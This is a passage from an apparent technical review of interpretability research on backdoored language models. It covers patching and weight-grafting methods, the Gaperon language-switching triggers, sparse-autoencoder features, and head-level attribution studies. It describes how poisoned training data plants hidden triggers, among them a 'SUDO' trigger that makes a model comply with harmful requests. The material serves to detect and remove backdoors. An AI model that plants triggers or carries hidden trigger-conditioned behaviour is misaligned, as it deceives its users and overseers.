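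The table also shows that a failed installation is ambiguous. If a detector has a removal fraction of 100% and an installation fraction of 0%, the clean model may be unable to use its signal (case A), or the backdoor may need a second detector as well (case B). Installing the whole stream after the last detector distinguishes the two cases. The payload then appears in case B, because the stream carries both detectors' signals, but not in case A, because the clean model still cannot use the signal.

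If the detectors are in different layers, the curves show how they combine. Suppose that in case B one detector is in layer 5 and the other is in layer 12. If either is sufficient, the installation curve rises at layer 5, but the removal curve stays at 0% until layer 12 because the second detector still detects the trigger after the first one's signal is removed. The installation curve is therefore above the removal curve between these layers, which is a sign of redundancy. If both are required, the removal curve rises at layer 5 and the installation curve at layer 12. This resembles case A for a few layers, except that in case A the installation curve doesn't rise until layer 28.

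The fullest analyses of this asymmetry concern same-model patching. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two arrangements OR and AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separate amounts. If each detector supplied half of the payload score, removing one would give 50%, as would installing one in case B. The researchers searched for circuits in both directions and classified a connection as part of an AND gate if they found it only by breaking the behaviour, an OR gate if only by restoring it, and an ADDER gate if both ways. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies circuits in models during post-training, uses the same classification.

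Chen and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small, using three ordinary language tasks and no backdoor. In one task, the model has to identify who receives an object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing one connection of a supposed AND gate changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing one connection of a supposed OR gate changed it very little. Across the three tasks, removing circuits found by searching in both directions impaired the model more than removing equally large circuits found only by breaking the behaviour, which is what we would expect if the one-way search had missed working duplicates. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different functions.

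The classification requires the two searches to return circuits of similar size. If one circuit has many more connections, ADDER connections missing from the smaller one look like AND or OR connections. Patching between two models can also cause misclassification. In same-model patching, both runs use the same weights, so the components that use a detector's signal are present in both. In case A, the clean model lacks those components. Removal would then find a single detector but installation would miss it, and the classification would label the detector as part of an AND gate even though it has no partner.

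Redundancy in real models is also less tidy than an OR gate. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes components that act at the same time and are each sufficient from backups that become active only when the usual component fails. Experiments that change one component at a time can miss both kinds, but backups tend to compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect. If a backup detector did the same here, removing the main detector would lower the score from 6 to 3.6, a removal fraction of 0.3. That effect would be easy to see, but it would also be easy to mistake the main detector for a minor component.

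### Changed weights or changed inputs

In both cases, the layer-28 MLP's output differs between the two models, and patching it gives 100% in both directions. But the poisoning changed the MLP's weights only in case A. In case B, the output differs only because the input contains s.

To separate these causes, write f_B and f_C for the function that the component computes in the backdoored and clean models, and x_B and x_C for its inputs. The difference in its output is

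f_B(x_B) − f_C(x_C) = [f_B(x_B) − f_C(x_B)] + [f_C(x_B) − f_C(x_C)]

The first bracket compares two sets of weights on the same input, and the second compares two inputs under the same weights. If we measure the MLP layer's outputs by how much they add to the payload score, the output is 8 in the backdoored model and 0 in the clean one. In case A, the clean weights produce 0 from x_B, so the weight part is 8 and the input part is 0. In case B, they produce 8 from x_B, so the weight part is 0 and the input part is 8. Nothing before the detector has changed, so its inputs are the same in both models and its difference is entirely a weight part.

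However, the split depends on the order of comparison. The weights could also be compared on the clean input, as f_B(x_C) − f_C(x_C). In case A this is 0, because x_C contains no s for the changed weights to act on, so the input part accounts for the whole difference of 8. Both answers are valid, because the MLP layer's contribution needs both its new weights and the new signal, and crediting all of it to either one is an arbitrary choice. In case B both orders give the same answer. Computing both is therefore useful, since a disagreement is a sign that changes in different places depend on each other.

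Weight grafting measures these quantities directly, because the component goes on reading the recipient's own activations. In the constructed example, the grafts give:

| Graft | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detector weights into the backdoored model | 100% removed | 100% removed |
| Clean MLP weights into the backdoored model | 100% removed | 0% removed |
| Backdoored detector weights into the clean model | 0% installed | 100% installed |
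| Backdoored MLP weights into the clean model | 0% installed | 0% installed |
| Both sets of backdoored weights into the clean model | 100% installed | 100% installed |

Putting the clean MLP weights into the backdoored model distinguishes the two cases, because the payload disappears in case A and stays in case B. The activation patch on the same component removed the payload in both. The graft also doesn't require the researcher to have found the detector first. If the researcher has found it, they can check the result by putting the backdoored detector into a clean model. In this example, that produces the same network as putting the clean MLP layer into the backdoored model, so the two experiments should give the same score. In real models, different scores would point to other changed components that the example leaves out.

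Grafting backdoored MLP weights into the clean model fails in both cases because no s reaches them. In case A, single grafts into the clean model therefore miss both components. Sun and colleagues also graft from a specialised model into its base, but their score avoids part of the problem because it uses an internal direction linked to instruction following. They found the direction by averaging the difference between the specialised model's internal states on inputs with and without an instruction. A backdoor version could find the direction of s by comparing triggered prompts with prompts that contain fake triggers. Grafting the detector's weights into the clean model would produce s in both cases, whether or not any later layer reads it, so a score based on this direction would test recognition separately from the payload.

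The result also depends on which of a component's weights are swapped. For a head, Sun and colleagues swapped only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the weights that produce keys and values. A head picks up keys and values from earlier tokens. If poisoning altered the keys at the trigger's tokens, this swap would leave the alteration in place, and the graft could make the detector look unchanged.

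### Grafting experiments on learned facts

In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) extended grafting by choosing the token positions at which to swap weights. They call this dynamic weight grafting, and the version presented at ICLR is titled *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. Their models had learned new facts and contained no backdoor, but they asked a question similar to ours, which is whether the fine-tuned model's decisive computation happens when it reads a name or when it is about to give the answer.

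They object to activation patching because replacing the residual stream also overwrites everything computed earlier, which makes it hard to tell whether a component adds information or passes it on. Their procedure runs the model on the prompt one token at a time. For each token, they swap in the chosen fine-tuned weights, run the model, and restore the pretrained weights. Later tokens can attend to the keys and values computed with the swapped weights. The residual stream stays intact, and each swapped component computes what its fine-tuned version would compute from that stream.

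The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on about 10,000 examples generated from 1,000 invented film records. The main dataset used real actors and invented films. Given a test prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the model had to supply the co-star's name. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the first token of that name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

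Grafting all the fine-tuned weights at just two places, the actor's name and the last token, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Grafting them everywhere else left accuracy close to zero. In some cases, grafting at one place recovered some of the accuracy. Gemma reached 53% with fine-tuned weights only at the last token, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. GPT-2 XL reached 28% with fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name.

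The GPT-2 XL result corresponds to case B. The fine-tuned weights added information about the co-star to the residual stream at the actor's name, and for some prompts the pretrained weights at the last token could turn that information into an answer. In Gemma, the fine-tuned weights at the last token could often retrieve the co-star from a name that only pretrained weights had processed. The two routes are therefore partly redundant, although neither recovered the full accuracy alone. A comparable backdoor experiment would graft weights at the trigger's tokens and at the last token, separately and together. If grafting at the last token alone installed the payload, the changed weights there could recognise the trigger without a changed detector at the trigger itself.

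Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models to find out which weights matter at the last token. Both had learned sentences of the same form, but only one had learned the facts in the direction being tested. They relied on the known fact that training a language model on "A starred with B" often doesn't teach it to complete "B starred with". The model without the tested facts serves much the same purpose as a clean twin, because comparing the two removes the effect of learning the task's format.

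In Gemma and Llama 3, grafting the attention output matrices and MLP layers at the last token worked nearly as well as grafting the full attention and MLP layers there. Most of the recovery came from the output matrices and MLP layers in the last quarter of the network. Leaving out the output matrices lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. An activation patch that copied only each head's short vector would have missed the change in these matrices. The remaining attention weights made little difference as long as both models had learned the task, but a mixture that included a pretrained model also needed task-trained attention weights at the actor's name.

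These results apply only partly to backdoors. The models had between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters, and most of the training text came from templates. When Gemma was trained on 20 Wikipedia articles and rewritten versions of them, the two places together still recovered nearly all of the accuracy, but each route alone was weaker. Gentler fine-tuning also weakened the separate routes. The scoring was generous too. In one example from Gemma, grafting at the actor's name gave the correct token a probability of 1.6%, compared with 36.5% for "a", and the answer still counted as correct. Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing weights from two models can make the network's predictions uncertain, so it defaults to common words. With a backdoor, that would look like a failed installation or a successful removal, so the researcher should check that a grafted model still answers ordinary prompts normally.

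## A language-switching trigger traced from recognition to output

The most detailed account of a trigger circuit comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three studies by overlapping teams at the French research institute Inria traced the trigger's effect through these models. All three used only same-model patching.

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, which later papers call 1B, 8B and 24B. The models have 16, 32 and 40 layers, respectively, with 32 attention heads per layer. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. For each trigger, the developers mixed 25,600 poisoned texts into the 2 to 4 trillion tokens of training data, and each model was trained on every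 poisoned text once. A poisoned text begins in English and switches to the other language after the trigger, which often appears in the middle of a sentence.

On 1,000 new English documents, the French trigger succeeded 91.2% of the time in the 1B model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger was at most 1.6 percentage points behind, which is surprising because French made up 24–39% of the training data and German less than 1%. The imbalance between the two languages recurs in almost every experiment below.

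### Where the trigger forms

To find where the models recognise the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues took prompts that ended in a fake trigger and replaced their activations with those from the same prompts with the real trigger, one layer and token position at a time. They scored each patch by how much it raised the log probability of the first French or German token that should follow. With one exception, the trigger information gathered at the last trigger token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. This took at most the first four of 32 layers in the 8B model, and the first four to seven of 40 in the 24B model. They suggest that recognition may happen in the first few layers regardless of the model's depth.

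The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, where the information first gathered at the end of the first trigger word and did not move to the last trigger token until around layer 12 of 16.

### Heads shared with ordinary language

The researchers then ran two searches for the attention heads involved. One compared real triggers with fake ones. The other used no triggers, but compared an English passage with its translation and looked for heads that made a continuation in the translation's language more likely. In both searches, they patched in a head's average output over all prompts of one kind, so a patch could transfer only information that those prompts had in common.

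They kept the ten strongest heads from each search and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Across the three model sizes and two languages, the index between the trigger heads and the language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the two sets of ten had three to six heads in common. The index for two sets of ten that share x heads is x / (20 − x), so identical sets would give 1.

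This overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the 1B model, which has 512 heads, two random sets of ten would share three or more heads less than once in a thousand draws. Drawing from the whole model may be too easy a baseline, since late heads could have more influence on the next token in any task. But even if both sets for the 8B model were drawn at random from the top third of the network, which has about 350 heads, they would share only 0.3 heads on average, compared with the five or six that the real sets share.

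The name "trigger heads" is a little misleading. In the 8B model, most of them are in the top third of the network, long after the trigger has formed, so they can score highly without helping to recognise it. The overlap is therefore mainly evidence about the payload. The trigger produces French partly through heads the model also uses to continue French text.

Poisoning is unlikely to have created the language heads. Italian and Spanish have no triggers, yet the search without triggers found many of the same heads for them as for French and German. In the 8B model, any two of the four languages shared five to eight heads.

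Lasnier and colleagues also took the most widely shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the trigger and the text belonged to the same language, the similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases. It was closer to zero when the languages differed. For French it was only 0.37 in the 8B model and 0.13 in the 1B model, so even a shared head produces different outputs after the trigger and after ordinary French.

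To test whether the models need the shared heads, the researchers disabled them and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. For German, perplexity rose at all three model sizes, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so disabling the heads damages ordinary German along with the backdoor. For French, it barely changed in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think the larger models learned several ways of producing French because they had so much French training data, and that the others compensate when these heads are disabled. They did not test this directly, but redundant components do behave this way.

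### Word order and token order

Kulumba and colleagues traced one case, the French trigger in the 8B model, in much more detail. They also tried the German trigger, but the patching curves were too noisy to interpret.

The French trigger has three words of three tokens each. Reordering the words usually made little difference. The success rate was 98.9% in the original order and between 96.2% and 96.6% in four of the other five orders, but it fell to 69.8% when the words were completely reversed. Shuffling all nine tokens across word boundaries mostly disabled the trigger. French tokens outscored English ones on 98% of prompts with the real trigger, but on only 12% with shuffled tokens. The median logit difference after shuffling was −0.5, nearly the same as with no trigger.

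Recognition therefore depends much more on intact words than on their order. Every reordered trigger contained all three words, so the test doesn't show whether two would be enough. But the model did learn a wider pattern than the exact phrase in its training data, as did some of the sleeper agents, which responded to fragments of their tag.

A shuffled trigger is also a good control for patching. It contains the same tokens as the real trigger, so a component that responds to the real trigger but not the shuffled one must depend on how the tokens combine.

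### Composition in the early layers

For most experiments, Kulumba and colleagues made a corrupted run by replacing the trigger tokens' embeddings with random noise, and copied activations from the triggered run into the corrupted one. They used 100 prompts, with five noise samples for each. They count layers from 0, so the last is layer 31.

When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at all nine trigger positions, French output returned almost completely even at layer 0. This is unsurprising because the tokens themselves identify the trigger. Restoring the stream only at the last trigger token was a more useful test. Recovery was then close to zero in the first layers, rose most steeply at layers 4 and 5, and levelled off after layer 7. Over these layers, information about the whole phrase reaches the last token, a process they call composition.

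Only attention can do this, so the researchers patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest recovered 2–3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for about 20–25%. With shuffled tokens, every head's effect was close to zero. So the heads respond to the trigger, but no single head is responsible for detecting it.

If the effect is spread out like this, a removal patch on one head might lower the payload score by only a few percent, which is hard to distinguish from noise. That is another reason to start with the whole stream or with groups of heads when searching for a detector by patching between two models.

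To explain the word-order result, Kulumba and colleagues propose that some heads first combine the tokens of each word, and others then add the three words' contributions to the stream at the last token. Because addition does not depend on order, the words can appear in almost any sequence. Attention weights give this some support. In layers 3 to 6, the last trigger token attended mostly to the last four trigger tokens, while attention over shuffled tokens had no clear pattern. The explanation does not account for the complete reversal. The researchers suggest that reversing the words puts them in positions that later heads are not adapted to.

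### Noise and neutral words

Noise can do more damage than intended. In six of the ten cases the researchers inspected, the corrupted model produced broken text, such as repeated characters or HTML tags, instead of English. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts with a second kind of corruption, which replaced the trigger tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of".

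The median logit difference in the corrupted runs was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with neutral words, so neutral words returned the model to English more firmly. From layer 7 onwards, recovery scores under the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. But at layer 3, restoring the last trigger token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with neutral words.

The denominator is the gap between the triggered and corrupted runs, which was about 6.4 logits with noise and 7.9 with neutral words. That difference of less than a quarter is too small to explain the result. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise at the other trigger positions disrupts the heads in layers 4 to 7, so they cannot use the restored token, while neutral words leave them working.

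They conclude that the overall structure is the same under both methods, including the steep rise at layers 4 and 5. It is doubtful that the rise is the same, because if almost half of the effect is recoverable at layer 3, composition has begun earlier than the noise experiments suggest. An earlier start would also fit better with the results of Lasnier and colleagues, who also used words as fake triggers and found the trigger fully formed in the 8B model by about layer 4.

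### Passage through the middle layers

After composition, the trigger's effect stays at the last token until the end of the network. Patching the MLP layers between 5 and 30 one at a time gave recovery scores between −5% and −20%. The researchers attribute these negative scores to a mismatch between the one restored output and its corrupted surroundings, and conclude that no MLP in this range adds to the trigger signal.

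To follow the signal through the model, they trained a linear probe at each layer, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether a text is French or English. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer. The signal must still have been present in these layers, because overwriting the residual stream at the last token in any one of them stopped the French output.

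The researchers cast doubt on their own abstract's claim that the signal is orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural language direction, which separates French from English. If the claim is right, a defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the backdoor. They computed the natural direction by averaging the differences between 30 French sentences and their English equivalents, but the individual differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. They write that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to".

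The probes also have two problems. They were trained on 30 sentence pairs, and many different boundaries can separate 60 points in 4,096 dimensions, so a probe that uses one of them may miss other directions that carry information about French. And in an ordinary French sentence, the text so far and the next word are in the same language, but in a triggered prompt the text so far is English and Latin while the next word will be French. A probe that had learned to track the language of the input would therefore give the same result that Kulumba and colleagues found.

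Work on models without backdoors makes such a split plausible. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the components behind a probe's reading of a concept and the components behind the model's output on the same prompts. Each set included many components that the other didn't, and disabling the ones found only in the probe's set lowered the concept score for most concepts. A probe can therefore depend on computation that is partly separate from the computation that produces the next word.

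The safest conclusion is that these particular probes do not detect the trigger signal. It remains an open question whether the signal is orthogonal to French in any stronger sense.

The middle layers may also do more than this account suggests. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average (with a standard deviation of 15 points), and blocking attention to the trigger tokens had the largest effect at layers 0 and 17. Lasnier and colleagues had also found that a head in layer 17 was among the strongest for both triggers. But when Kulumba and colleagues disabled the attention output of layer 17, the trigger mostly still worked, and they say the layer's role is unclear.

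### Readout by the last MLP layer

The MLP in layer 31, the final layer, had the largest effect of any single component. Restoring its output recovered about 62–63% of the shift to French, nearly three times as much as restoring layer 17's attention. Kulumba and colleagues call this step the readout because the MLP turns the signal in the residual stream into higher logits for French tokens.

The figure includes the effects of every earlier layer, so it doesn't isolate this MLP's contribution to the backdoor. According to the researchers, the same MLP processes both the trigger signal and ordinary French, which would make it hard to disable the readout without harming the model's French.

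They also tested how far the effect depends on the last trigger token. In a triggered run, they replaced the stream at that position in one layer with its corrupted version. When the corruption used noise, this removed more than 100% of the effect at every layer, so the output fell below the corrupted baseline. When it used neutral words, this removed about 95% at the three layers they tried. They call the position a serial bottleneck.

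Overwriting the trigger's last token late in the network is bound to erase nearly all of the trigger's effect, because the trigger always came at the end of the prompt and the model predicts the next word from that position. The result at layer 15 is more informative. The other eight trigger tokens were intact and 16 later layers could have processed them again, but the model still did not switch to French. In this model, then, no late detector makes up for the loss of the early ones.

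The trigger was always at the end of the input, so the experiments cannot show how its signal would travel if more text followed. The bottleneck also doesn't provide a clean way to remove the backdoor. Corrupting the last token sometimes turned the output into nonsense, because that token's vector also holds information the model needs to continue the text.

### Features that detect and features that control

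If overwriting the whole vector does too much damage, perhaps a small part of it would do. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each h is the strength of that direction in the activation. Most h values are zero for any one activation. A feature is a direction together with its h value.

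The researchers trained autoencoders on three kinds of activation in the 1B and 8B models: attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. They first asked which features detect the trigger. They recorded whether a feature was active at the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts, then compared this with its activity on 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 pretraining documents without triggers. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that fall on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

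F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A feature needs both high recall and high precision to get a high F1 score. One attention feature was active on 99.4% of the French-triggered prompts, but only 21.3% of its activations were on such prompts, so its F1 was 0.35.

Two further tests, each on 100 prompts, checked whether features control the behaviour. Ablation sets up to ten of the best-scoring features to zero on triggered prompts and measures how often the model still switches language. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations on untriggered prompts and measures how often the model switches. Within one model, ablation tests whether features are necessary for the switch, and steering tests whether they are sufficient. Rebuilding an activation is never perfect and can break the backdoor by itself, so Antoun and colleagues counted an ablation only if the model still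 switched at least half the time when activations were rebuilt without ablating any features.

The table gives results for layer 15 of the 8B model. Each row describes one autoencoder, trained on data in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger.

| Activation | Trigger | Best F1 | Switches with steering | Switches before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.000 | 1% | 97% → 100% |
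| MLP output | French | 1.000 | 1% | 100% → 98% |
| Residual stream | French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| Attention output | German | 1.000 | 0% | 93% → 96% |
| MLP output | German | 1.000 | 0% | 94% → 90% |
| Residual stream | German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% → 0% |

Features from the three kinds of activation detect the trigger equally well by F1 score, but only the residual-stream features control the output. An auditor could use the attention feature with a perfect score to flag triggered prompts, but deleting it would not change the output.

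We would expect this from the circuit map. By layer 15 the trigger signal has been in the residual stream for several layers. The attention and MLP outputs of layer 15 are small additions to that stream, so they can reflect the signal without passing it on. Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP autoencoders for the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26, and did not test the attention outputs of layers 3 to 7, where the trigger forms. Their result shows that some features detect the trigger without controlling the switch, but it does not show whether the features of the heads that first recognise the trigger would control it.

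A high F1 score can also overstate how specifically a feature detects a trigger. The comparison texts included neither fake nor shuffled triggers, so a feature that responded to only the final Latin word could score close to 1. The residual-stream autoencoder in the table shows the problem directly, because the same feature is its best detector of both the French and German triggers. That feature's being active can indicate to later layers that a trigger is present, but not which language should follow.

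In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible had at least one feature that detected both triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. No layer in the 1B model had such a feature.

### Stopping the switch and causing it

Ablation stopped both triggers, but steering worked only for French. With a separate series of autoencoders, one for almost every layer of the 8B model's residual stream, steering into French succeeded at most 54% of the time, at layer 22, and steering into German never succeeded more than 1% of the time. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the small amount of German in the training data might be enough for the full trigger to work but not for steering with a single direction.

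Another of their results weakens that explanation. They also trained autoencoders on data without triggers, to imitate an auditor who does not know the trigger. At layer 15, one residual-stream feature from these autoencoders steered untriggered prompts into German 93% of the time, and another steered them into French 91% of the time. A single direction can evidently push the model into German, but the features that detect the German trigger do not supply it, perhaps because they encode the presence of a trigger and something else selects the language.

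The successful French steering is fragile as well. The researchers trained four residual-stream autoencoders with different settings at layer 15. Two eliminated the French switch just by reconstructing the activation. With the third, ablation reduced switching from 89% to 28%, but steering worked on only 4% of prompts. The fourth is the one in the table. Its 95% interval for steering, from 81% to 94%, accounts for the choice of prompts but not for picking the best of several autoencoders. Suppression by ablation is more robust, since it worked for both languages and across many early and middle layers.

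At layer 31, after the last MLP has run, the best French feature raised the probability of common French words but had an F1 of only 0.32. Steering with the layer's features produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them raised the rate of French output slightly, from 71% to 77%. Yet a gradient estimate, often used in patching to save computation, ranked the top feature among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts. The estimate correctly identified a feature involved in writing French, but exact ablation showed that the switch did not depend on it.

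The difference between detecting and controlling features also appears outside backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored thousands of features in two Gemma 2 models for how closely they matched the input and how well they steered the output. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly reflected the input, those in the last third mostly affected the output, and those in between did little of either by these measures. One feature responded to the word "primary" but could not steer the model towards that concept. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

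### Recognition, payload and the missing clean model

In the 8B model, recognition and payload occur in widely separated layers. Heads in the first eight layers respond to the trigger but not to shuffled versions of it. The last MLP layer produces the French output, together with late heads that also serve ordinary language. A signal between these stages does neither job but can be used to stop the payload, which is why intervening on the layer-15 features is so effective. A search that labels every important component as either detector or payload would have no correct label for this signal.

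These experiments were run within one model, so they do not show which parts the poisoning changed. The success of French steering shows that the backdoored model's later layers produce French in response to a certain direction, but not whether they would have done so without poisoning.

The backdoor could therefore still be case B of the constructed example, with only the early heads changed, or case A, with the later layers changed too. The shared language heads favour case B but don't settle the matter, because poisoning could have adjusted the weights of a head that already existed. The probes detected English until the last layer, which might favour case A, since a signal the model already used for French should look more like French. However, the probe results are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

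With a clean twin, one could test this directly by applying an installation patch to the residual stream at the last token after layer 7. If the twin then continued in French, that would suggest case B, while continuing in English would suggest case A.

The main obstacle is the compute needed to train an exact twin without the triggers. Godey and colleagues used 164,000 GPU-hours to train the 8B Gaperon model, and a twin would need about as many again. All three Gaperon sizes contain both triggers, and the developers spread the poisoned texts throughout pretraining, so an intermediate checkpoint is a safe substitute only if it dates from before the first of those texts.

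## Backdoor circuits added by fine-tuning

When an attacker adds a backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model, the original model can serve as a clean reference. Training a clean twin takes only one more fine-tuning run. The main studies of such backdoors have made little use of a clean model, and most patch or disable components only in the backdoored model.

### Early MLP layers in GPT-2

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was one of the first attempts to locate a backdoor's components. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium on paragraphs from books. In 3% of the paragraphs, they inserted a three-word trigger phrase near the beginning and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. They measured attack success as the average toxicity probability a classifier assigned to the model's output. By this measure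 the backdoor was weak, scoring 0.29 on triggered prompts and 0.03 on untriggered ones.

To find the important modules, they used a kind of same-model patching, replacing each module's output on triggered prompts with its average over prompts without the trigger. Replacing the MLP output in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing the attention output in those layers left it at 0.25 or 0.26. Replacing the first MLP's output lowered the score to 0, but the model no longer wrote coherent text. From layer 9 onwards, replacing a module's output had no significant effect.

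They then tried to rebuild the backdoor from a much simpler part. They collected a module's outputs on many inputs and used principal component analysis to find the directions a₁, a₂, … along which the outputs varied most. They replaced the whole module with a function that uses only r of these directions:

f(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ · h)aᵣ

Here h is the module's input vector. The substitute measures how far h extends along each direction and outputs a scaled copy of that direction. The scaling factors σ are its only free parameters, and it does none of the module's other computation.

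In a three-layer toy model trained on lists of words, a trigger word switched the output from positive words to negative ones. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the first MLP with a substitute that used a single direction, scaled by a factor σ. The substitute exactly matched the original score on triggered inputs, partly because they had tuned σ to reproduce the original scores. But the same value of σ also gave nearly the right scores on four other kinds of input. Reducing σ to 60% of that value removed the backdoor.

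In GPT-2 Medium, the MLP substitutes worked only partly. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with their average outputs lowered the score from 0.29 to 0.12. Substitutes with two directions each raised it to 0.19, recovering about 40% of the loss. With other scaling factors, the substitutes reduced the score to 0.07, below the level with average outputs.

The researchers also put such substitutes into a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor. The toxicity score on triggered prompts rose from 0.00 to 0.03, and to 0.06 when they also overwrote 40% of the trigger tokens' embedding weights with those of a swear word. This resembles an installation, although it changes weights instead of copying activations. The effect is small, and some of it may come directly from the swear word, since the altered embedding makes the trigger resemble one before any layer processes it.

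Lamparth and Reuel concluded that the early MLPs and the embedding matter most to the backdoor. But in their own training experiments, freezing the layer-2 MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning lowered the final score to 0.14, compared with 0.29 without freezing. Freezing the layer-22 MLP, where ablation had little effect, lowered it to 0.12. These results suggest that ablation shows where the backdoor formed in one training run, but that it can form elsewhere when some weights are frozen.

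These experiments did not separate the components that recognise the trigger from those that produce the payload. In the toy model, the trigger word produced its own cluster of internal states after the first MLP, and that MLP's output already favoured negative words. In GPT-2 Medium, the ablations show which modules the backdoor needs but not what each one contributes.

### A causal score for attention heads

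*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares clean and backdoored versions of BERT, an older model, on sentiment classification. In the backdoored versions, a small set of attention heads directed most of their attention to the trigger tokens, a pattern absent from the clean versions. The comparison did not involve patching, so it does not show whether the payload depends on those heads.

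In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested attention heads causally in two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They used LoRA to add three backdoors. Lines of Shakespeare around a news article made the model mislabel it, "Current year: 2024" made it give a fixed refusal, and "SUDO" made it comply with harmful requests.

For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many triggered prompts. They then put this average, ā, in place of the head's output on an untriggered prompt x and measured how much more probable the payload y became:

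score = P(y | x, head output = ā)^(1/|y|) − P(y | x)^(1/|y|)

|y| is the number of tokens in the payload. The exponent converts the probability of the whole text into a typical probability per token, so that long payloads do not all score near zero. This is same-model patching, and it tests sufficiency. Most heads scored close to zero. One of the strongest, in layer 30 of Llama-2's 32, raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20%. A head that late is more likely to help write the payload than to recognise the trigger.

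To test whether the highest-scoring heads were necessary, they set those heads' outputs to zero on triggered prompts. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, and called the result a backdoor vector. They subtracted this vector from the residual stream at the last token of triggered prompts, or added it on untriggered ones. The table gives attack success rates, using the best layer for each vector experiment.

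| Model | Payload | Trigger present | 32 heads set to zero | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong label | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong label | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

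The paper's best-known result, repeated in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, is that disabling about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by over 90%. But the cut exceeds 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, object that the effect is inconsistent and does not carry over between types of backdoor. They add that Yu and colleagues did not measure how much the ablation damaged the model, which the attack success rate does not measure on its own. Setting 32 random heads to zero would have been a useful comparison.

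As a control, the vector experiments also used vectors made from 32 random heads. These changed attack success by at most about 10 percentage points, so the choice of heads matters. Still, subtracting the vector is weaker evidence that the heads are necessary than disabling them, because subtraction can push the residual stream well past its untriggered state. This may be why subtraction nearly eliminated Llama-2's fixed refusal while disabling the heads did not.

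In Llama-2, adding the vector worked best in layers 3 and 5, subtracting it worked best in layers 16 and 17, and neither had much effect after layer 27. A vector that directly raised the payload's logits should also work in the last layers, so this one seems to need further processing, like the signal in the middle layers of the French backdoor. However, the vector combines outputs from heads at many depths, so adding it at layer 5 inserts information that the model normally computes much later. The best layer for adding it therefore does not show where the model finishes recognizing the trigger.

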